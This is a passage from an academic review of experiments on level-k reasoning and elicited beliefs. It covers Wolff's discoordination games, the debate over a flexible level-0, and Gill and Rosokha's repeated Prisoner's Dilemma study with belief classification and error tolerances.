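This is stronger evidence against salience-based level-k than the poor fit in hide-and-seek, because the test used each person's own starting belief and let the level shares take any value. But it comes from only one game with 72 people, who made their guesses after choosing. Wolff suggests that perhaps only a minority of people follow level-k reasoning in such games.

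### Choosing 27, 30 or 33

A later study, *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players* (Wolff, 2023), used a discoordination game in which the options also differ in value. Each of two players chooses 27, 30 or 33 and receives that amount in euros if the other chooses a different number. If they choose the same number, both get nothing.

Against uniform play, each number wins two thirds of the time, so 27, 30 and 33 have expected payoffs of 18, 20 and 22, and a level-1 player chooses 33. A level-2 player is certain the opponent will choose 33 and so chooses 30, the best of the remaining numbers. A level-3 player is certain the opponent will choose 30 and so chooses 33, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels. If level-0 players always pick 33 instead, the odd and even levels swap choices. Under both assumptions about level 0, no player above level 0 chooses 27.

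In the symmetric equilibrium, players choose the three numbers with probabilities of 26, 34 and 40 percent. Among 168 participants, the actual shares were 31, 21 and 48 percent. Wolff ran 18 variations with other amounts, more options or different ways of paying people. In all of them, participants chose the second-highest amount less often than in equilibrium, and in 14 the shares fell at some point as the amount rose.

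After playing, 58 of the participants estimated how often the others had chosen each number. They earned an extra €2 if all three estimates were within two percentage points of the truth. Wolff used a cluster analysis to group people with similar beliefs. The last column gives the best reply to each group's average belief.

| Average belief in 27, 30 and 33 (percent) | People | Chose 27, 30 and 33 | Best reply |
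|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 36, 32 | 20 | 4, 3, 13 | 33 |
| 22, 52, 26 | 13 | 5, 1, 7 | 33 |
| 18, 34, 48 | 8 | 5, 2, 1 | 27 |
| 37, 46, 17 | 7 | 0, 1, 6 | 33 |
| 52, 25, 23 | 4 | 0, 2, 2 | 33 |
| 42, 15, 44 | 3 | 0, 2, 1 | 30 |
| 8, 93, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 33 |
| 98, 0, 2 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 33 |

About a third of the participants held roughly the uniform belief of level 1, and most of them chose 33, as level 1 predicts. No group was close to certain of 33, the level-2 belief. The two people who were nearly certain of 30 chose 33, as level 3 predicts, though Wolff treats them as outliers. The eight people in the third row held roughly the belief a level-2 player would hold if level-1 players made payoff-sensitive errors, as in the noisy introspection model that Goeree and colleagues favour. Their best reply was 27, and five of them chose it.

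The second row shows the group that interests Wolff most. These 13 people, 22 percent of the total, held "centred" beliefs, which peak at the middle option and fall about equally on both sides. The share ranges from 22 to 47 percent depending on how many groups, from three to ten, the analyst asks for.

A level-0 that favours the middle could produce such a belief, but it wouldn't predict people's choices any better. The best reply to the centred belief is 33, the best reply to 33 is 30, and so on, just as with a uniform level-0. So a centred level-0 can't explain why five of the 13 chose 27, which gave up about €3.40 in expected earnings. Without these 13 people, the number choosing each amount would rise steadily with the amount, but this is weak evidence because only 14 people in the whole sample chose 27 and 12 chose 30.

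Centred reports may not reflect beliefs about other players. Wolff cites an experiment by Crosetto and colleagues (2020) in which people bid against a computer that they knew would choose uniformly at random. Asked how likely its bid was to fall in each of five equal ranges, most still gave the highest probability to an interior range. If people distort a known uniform distribution like this, some of the 13 could be level-1 players whose reports peak in the middle. The seven who chose 33 are consistent with this explanation.

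### From one game to another

Wolff looked for the same type in Goeree and colleagues' data from the 11–20 game, which gives a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Six of the 72 players had centred beliefs, and all six asked for 15 or 16. They gave the opponent only about a 15 percent chance of asking for 16, which is too low to justify asking for 15. Under their stated beliefs, the expected payoff was 20.5 from asking for 19 and only 18.1 from asking for 15. Wolff calls them "heuristic" players because payoff-sensitive errors would not make the worse choice the more common one. When Goeree and colleagues scrambled the order of the amounts, the centred group disappeared, which suggests that people need a natural middle to hold such beliefs.

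Six people are very few, so Wolff ran a new experiment to test whether beliefs in one game predict choices in another. The 99 participants first chose between 17, 20 and 23 under the same rules as before and stated their beliefs, then played the 11–20 game. One participant was excluded because of a software error. Of the 24 with centred beliefs in the first game, seven (29 percent) asked for less than 17 in the second, compared with seven of the other 74 (9 percent). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03).

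Wolff had specified this comparison on the basis of the earlier data, so the result is more credible than a pattern found by searching. It is still modest, because most people with centred beliefs asked for 17 or more, as most others did, and their most common request was 18. Inattention could also explain the link between the two games, since someone who isn't thinking hard may both put the most probability in the middle and ask for a middling amount. The study shows that centred reports carry some information about the person, but it doesn't identify the rule that turns the belief into a choice.

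### The price of a flexible level-0

Replacing the uniform level-0 lets the model fit more data, but fewer observations can contradict it. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, argue that level-0 should at least stay the same when only the strategic situation changes. They used the same sets of labels in hide-and-seek, discoordination and coordination games. Players win a coordination game by choosing the same label. Each set contained one odd label, such as "love" among "hate", "detest" and "dislike".

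If level-0 favours the odd label, discoordinators should choose it at levels 2 and 4, hiders at levels 3 and 4, and seekers at levels 1 and 4. One role therefore chooses it at each of levels 1 to 3, and all three roles choose it at level 4. Averaged over the three roles, people should choose the odd label at least a third of the time, whatever the mix of levels and even when there are eight labels. The results did not match this prediction.

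In his reply, *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, Crawford (2018) objects to keeping level-0 constant across such different games. In coordination games, people often ask which choice would be best if everybody followed the same rule, which isn't level-k reasoning. The objection is reasonable for coordination games, but it doesn't defend the model against Wolff's discoordination result, which is based on a level-0 measured for that game alone.

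The two sides also disagree about how flexible the hide-and-seek model is. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues count 18 possible patterns of hiders' and seekers' choices and find that plausible level-k models can produce seven of them. Crawford replies that the patterns aren't equally likely, that equilibrium models can't easily explain the one that occurred, and that fitting level-0 added only one yes-or-no choice to the model.

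That choice can recur in each new game, though. Crawford and Iriberri applied their estimated level shares to a card game where players picked the joker 56 and 64 percent of the time in the first round, against 40 percent in equilibrium. Their model predicted 56 and 51 percent, a good result for shares estimated elsewhere. But they selected the level-0 that fitted best among those that favoured the salient cards. This selection made little difference here, because the other version they report also did better than equilibrium.

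The best way to avoid choosing a level-0 to fit the data is to measure it without looking at play in the game. Li and Camerer (2021), in *Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games*, did this with an algorithm trained on where people look when they view pictures freely. It assigns a salience value to every point of a new image and adds no free parameters. In hide-and-seek games where players chose locations in images, seekers won more often than equilibrium predicts, and level-k models with the algorithm's values as level-0 could explain this.

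The algorithm can miss salience that comes from meaning. When 61 students tried to choose the same meeting place on a map, 59 percent chose a bridge, which the algorithm rated as highly salient, but 25 percent chose a spot marked with an x, which the algorithm did not rate as highly salient. Li and Camerer found that visual salience had only a small and statistically weak effect in games with payoff tables, the kind that most belief experiments use. Their measure therefore gives little reason to abandon a uniform level-0 in those games.

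## Beliefs over whole strategies in a repeated game (Gill and Rosokha, 2026)

In the experiments described so far, beliefs were about single actions, even when subjects played the same game many times. People who interact repeatedly may also think about how the other person will behave throughout the relationship, such as whether he will retaliate and whether he will forgive. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) apply level-k to complete plans for playing a repeated game. They also assign each person a level using both her choice and her stated belief, and they know of no earlier study that did so.

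### Turning a repeated game into one choice

In each round of their Prisoner's Dilemma, two players either cooperate or defect. Each gets R points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. R was 32, 40 or 48, and each subject faced only one of these values. After every round the game continued with probability 0.75, so it lasted four rounds on average.

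Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does, so every level from 1 up defects, and applying level-k round by round explains little about this game. Gill and Rosokha instead had subjects choose one of ten plans before the first round, and the computer then carried out both players' plans.

Each pair of plans determines the players' expected payoffs. Suppose Always Defect meets Grim, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for good. The player using Always Defect gets 50 points in the first round and 25 in every later one. The first round is a quarter of the expected length, so she averages 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 25 = 31.25 points a round. The same calculation for every pair gives a ten-by-ten payoff table, which turns the repeated game into a normal-form game where each player chooses a plan once.

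The table below gives each plan's average payoff per round, calculated from these rules, when the opponent is equally likely to choose any of the ten plans.

| Plan | What it does | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | Defects in every round | 32.8 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| Defect, then Grim | Defects once, then cooperates if the opponent has never defected | 31.0 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
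| Defect, then Tit-for-Tat | Defects once, then copies the opponent's last move | 30.8 | 32.7 | 34.7 |
| Random | Flips a coin in every round | 30.0 | 32.0 | 34.1 |
| Grim | Cooperates until the opponent defects, then always defects | 29.8 | 34.8 | 39.7 |
| Two Tits for a Tat | Cooperates first, then punishes a defection for two rounds | 29.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move | 29.4 | 34.5 | 39.5 |
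| Lenient Grim | Cooperates until the opponent defects twice in a row, then always defects | 29.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 |
| Tit for Two Tats | Defects only after two defections in a row | 28.9 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| Always Cooperate | Cooperates in every round | 28.0 | 34.4 | 40.8 |

A level-1 player therefore chooses Always Defect when R is 32 and Lenient Grim when R is 40 or 48. A level-2 player who expects Always Defect can't do better than defect throughout. If she expects Lenient Grim, her best reply is to defect once and then cooperate, because Lenient Grim keeps cooperating after a single defection. When R is 48, this earns her 48.5 points a round instead of 48.

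These predictions depend on the list of plans. Six of the ten plans start by cooperating, and Random does so half the time, so a level-1 player with a uniform belief over plans expects cooperation in the first round with probability 65 percent. Most of the plans also punish defection. If she instead believed that her opponent flipped a coin in every round, she would choose Always Defect for all three values of R. What "uniform" means depends on how the experimenter divides up the options, as with the duplicate button in game G1.

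### Asking about ten plans

In the experiment, 394 students at Purdue University each played 25 of these repeated games with randomly drawn partners. Eight of the ten plans were those that earlier researchers had most often inferred from round-by-round play. Before starting, the students played ten practice games against themselves, read the plans for three minutes and spent five minutes testing pairs of plans against each other. There were 55 possible pairs, and students ran an average of 16.2 tests, including repeats. They saw the payoffs for a single round but not the ten-by-ten table.

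In the first game, subjects chose a plan and were then unexpectedly asked how many times out of 100 the other participant would choose each plan. They answered the same question in the last game. A quadratic scoring rule paid up to 400 points, and a uniform answer guaranteed 220. The instructions told subjects that honest answers would earn the most on average, and subjects could choose whether to read the formula. They saw their opponents' moves in every game but never learned which plans had produced them.

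A clustering algorithm sorted the first set of beliefs into 35 groups and picked one member's belief to represent each group. The representative belief is exactly uniform in the largest group, which has 56 people, and close to uniform in five others. Together, these six groups contain 187 people, or 47 percent. By the last game, only 113 people (29 percent) were in near-uniform groups.

A slightly stricter definition of "near-uniform" would make the fall larger. Gill and Rosokha count a group as near-uniform if the root mean squared difference between its representative's probabilities and 10 percent is at most five percentage points. The largest group in the last game, with 44 people, is exactly at this limit. Its representative gives 20 percent to Always Defect and 15 percent to each of the other two plans that begin by defecting. A slightly lower limit would still include all 187 people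 in the first game but only 69 in the last.

Many of the other first-game beliefs favoured the simplest plans. Three groups (53 people) put about half or more of the probability on Always Defect. Another three (37 people) gave high probabilities to both Always Defect and Always Cooperate and spread the rest fairly evenly. Both plans ignore the opponent's moves and are easy to understand. Their popularity suggests that some people started from the plans that stood out, as in the hide-and-seek experiments, rather than from all ten equally.

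### Classifying choices and beliefs together

Gill and Rosokha have only two belief statements per person, too few to estimate a latent belief as Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker did, so they treat each stated belief as the person's actual belief. To fit a level, a subject must state a belief close to that level's belief and choose a plan close to a best reply to her stated belief.

They measure closeness by the share of expected payoff that a person gives up, after rescaling payoffs to run from 0 to 1. For example, when R is 32, someone with a uniform belief loses 9 percent by choosing Defect, then Grim instead of Always Defect. For beliefs, the loss from reporting b when the true distribution is x follows from the scoring rule:

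Σ(x − b)² / (1 + Σx²).

The same tolerance, η, applies to both losses. A level-1 player's belief must be within η of uniform. A level-1 player might choose any plan within η of the best reply to uniform play, and a level-2 player's belief must be within η of some distribution over those plans. When R is 32 and η is 0.113, only the three plans that begin by defecting qualify, so a level-2 player may expect any mixture of them.

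If η is close to zero, hardly anyone fits either level, and if it is large, almost everyone fits both. Gill and Rosokha choose the value that maximises the share of people who fit exactly one level, which they call the balance-optimal error tolerance. It is 0.113 in the first game and 0.118 in the last, and gives these results:

| Percent of subjects | Level 1 only | Level 2 only | Both | Neither |
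|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 14.7 | 20.1 | 34.5 | 30.7 |
| Last game | 7.6 | 32.7 | 25.6 | 34.1 |

Gill and Rosokha leave out levels above 2 because the calculations seem too demanding with ten plans. In a July 2026 version of the paper, they add that they exclude level-0 players because beliefs can't identify them. The difficulty of the calculations is also a reason to doubt level 2. Even finding the exact level-1 plan requires calculating the expected payoffs of a hundred pairs of plans, so subjects can have had only a rough idea of which plans do well.

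In the first game, about a quarter of people chose an exact best reply to their stated belief, compared with about 10 percent if they had chosen at random. Around half chose a plan that earned at least 95 percent of the best reply's rescaled payoff, but that standard is sometimes easy to meet. When R is 40, six of the ten plans meet it for someone with a uniform belief.

### Three people who always defect

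A subject's choice of strategy isn't enough to identify their level. When R is 32, Always Defect is the best reply to a uniform belief, so a subject who holds that belief and chooses Always Defect is level 1. One subject in this treatment chose it and was certain that the opponent would too, and Gill and Rosokha classify this subject as level 2. Another chose it but gave a probability of 50 percent each to Always Defect and Two Tits for a Tat. Always Defect is also the best reply to this belief, but the belief is far from that of either level, so the subject fits neither.

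Beliefs help here, but they can't separate level 2 from equilibrium, even though Gill and Rosokha list equilibrium thinking among the processes that beliefs can help distinguish from level-k. Always Defect is a best reply to itself, so a level-2 player, who is certain the opponent will choose it and chooses it too, has the same belief and strategy as someone in the equilibrium where both players choose Always Defect.

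The consensus effect is another possible explanation, since both players choose from the same ten plans and, in the first game, subjects stated their beliefs after choosing.

The results for high R fit this explanation better than they fit exact level-2 reasoning. When R is 48, an exact level-2 player expects Lenient Grim and defects in the first round. In a wider classification that splits the "both" category, the subjects labelled level 2 assigned Lenient Grim a probability of only 9 percent on average, and none of them chose a plan that starts by defecting. They most expected Always Cooperate (29 percent), which was also the plan they chose most often (36 percent). They may have been projecting their own plans onto others, or may just have expected people to cooperate when cooperation pays well.

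### What the tolerance lets in

A tolerance of 0.113 allows beliefs that are quite far from uniform. A subject can give one plan a probability of 43 percent, spread the rest evenly and still meet the condition for a level-1 belief. How a belief is classified also depends on R. When R is 48, the six plans that start by cooperating are all close enough to the best reply to count as possible level-1 choices. An equal mixture of those six is a permitted level-2 belief, and reporting a uniform belief over all ten plans instead loses less than 6 percent. Someone with an exactly uniform belief can therefore fit both levels. The same is true when R is 40, but not when R is 32.

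This helps explain why so few people fit only level 1 although nearly half were in near-uniform groups. In a wider and more informative classification, Gill and Rosokha take each person who fits both levels and lower the tolerance until her belief fits only one. This puts 41.6 percent of subjects at level 1 and 27.7 percent at level 2 in the first game. In the last game, 28.9 percent are at level 1 and 37.1 percent at level 2. The shift towards level 2 remains, but with this classification level 1 is the more common type at the start.

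When R is 40, the level-2 category is very sensitive to the tolerance. Always Defect loses 11.3 percent against uniform play, almost exactly the tolerance selected for the first game. The plan "Defect, then Tit-for-Tat" loses 11.8 percent, which matches the tolerance selected for the last game. With the last game's tolerance, every plan except Random counts as a possible level-1 choice. A level-2 belief can then be almost anything that gives Random little weight, so the level-2 label mainly indicates that someone chose a good reply to her beliefs.

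Gill and Rosokha also repeat the analysis with tolerances of about 0.10, near the bottom of the range they get by resampling their sessions. Averaged across the two games, the share of people who fit only level 2 falls from 26 to 20 percent, and the share who fit only level 1 rises from 11 to 14 percent. Their conclusions about experience and cognitive ability still hold, but the percentages at each level are only rough estimates.

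The "neither" category is just as mixed. Gill and Rosokha see signs of unsophisticated play in it, because its members expected more plans that start with defection when R was 48 than when it was 32, although a higher R makes cooperation more attractive. But some members may be pessimists who reason well. When R was 48, 39 percent of the category chose Always Defect, which is a best reply for someone certain that the opponent will always defect. Such a person counts as level 2 when R is 32 but as "neither" when R is 48, because at that value Always Defect is a poor reply to uniform play.

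### Ignorance and experience

A near-uniform belief over ten unfamiliar plans is weak evidence that someone imagines a random opponent. Subjects had tested at most 30 percent of the possible pairs of plans, and a person who can't tell how Grim differs in practice from Two Tits for a Tat has little reason to consider one more likely. Subjects' choices don't settle the question either. Those classified as level 1 in the wider scheme chose plans that start by defecting 76 percent of the time when R was 32 and only 2 percent when it was 48, as level 1 predicts. But subjects had to reply well to their stated belief to be classified this way, which guarantees much of the pattern. Someone with no idea what others would do could choose the same way after noticing that cooperation paid more at the higher R.

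Near-uniform beliefs became less common with experience, as they should if they reflect ignorance. Among people who fit exactly one level, the probability of being at level 2 was 22 percentage points higher in the last game than in the first. Gill and Rosokha describe this as a shift towards higher-level reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that people had watched 24 opponents and learned what to expect. Gill and Rosokha's 2024 analysis of the experiment supports this explanation, because subjects became more optimistic about cooperation after meeting a cooperative opponent. When R is 32, learning that others often defect would turn a uniform belief into a level-2 belief without any extra step of reasoning.

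In *Information and beliefs in a repeated normal-form game*, Danz, Fehr and Kübler (2012) separated learning from reasoning by withholding feedback in one treatment of an experiment where subjects repeatedly chose actions and stated beliefs. In the treatments with feedback, strategic play increased by 15 percent over time and higher-level beliefs by 18 percent. Without feedback, the increases were 2 and 6 percentage points, and neither actions nor beliefs reached significantly higher levels. Practice alone therefore seems to have little effect. These subjects chose single actions in a different game, but the result makes it likely that much of the shift among the Purdue students also came from watching others.

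### Cognitive ability

Subjects in the Purdue experiment also took an 11-question test of completing visual patterns. Among those who fit exactly one level, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 9-percentage-point higher probability of being at level 2 (p = 0.002). The difference is 13 to 14 points with lower tolerances and 7 to 8 points with higher ones. It is 4.5 points when Gill and Rosokha drop the tolerance limit and assign everybody to the level whose belief fits better. The difference is statistically significant in every version, as is the effect of experience, which is 14 points in the last one.

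The link is therefore fairly robust, but it could have several causes. People who score well may take the extra step of working out what a level-1 player would do. Or they may understand the ten plans better and so have a definite opinion about which ones others will choose, which doesn't require thinking about anyone else's beliefs. If high scorers were learning faster from their opponents' moves, the link should have been stronger in the last game than in the first. Gill and Rosokha found no sign of this (p > 0.7), so people seem to bring the advantage with them to the first game.

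### Levels estimated separately from beliefs and choices

Requiring a choice and a belief to fit the same level excludes people whose answers conflict. Danz and colleagues instead estimated each person's level once from actions and once from beliefs, so the two estimates could differ. They found the estimates highly consistent, though less so for people at lower levels. In the fourteen-game study, by contrast, stated beliefs looked more strategic than actions.

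The designs may account for much of the difference. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel report in *Online Appendix for Beliefs in Repeated Games* that Danz and colleagues used a single three-by-three game, played 20 times and solvable by repeatedly deleting dominated actions. All sufficiently high levels play the equilibrium in such a game, so someone who has settled on equilibrium play will look consistent however she got there. Low levels require a particular combination of belief and action, and the two estimates agreed less at those levels.

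Agreement between estimated levels also doesn't mean that people always acted on their beliefs. The best-response rate in that experiment was only 63 percent, and an estimate based on many rounds can average out many lapses. Feedback may also help people bring their actions and beliefs into line. Aoyagi and colleagues report that in the repeated games of Hyndman and colleagues' 2012 study, best-response rates rose from 60 percent in the first ten rounds to 73 percent in the next ten in one pair of games, and from 49 to 63 percent in the other. The subjects in the fourteen-game study had no such opportunity to adjust.
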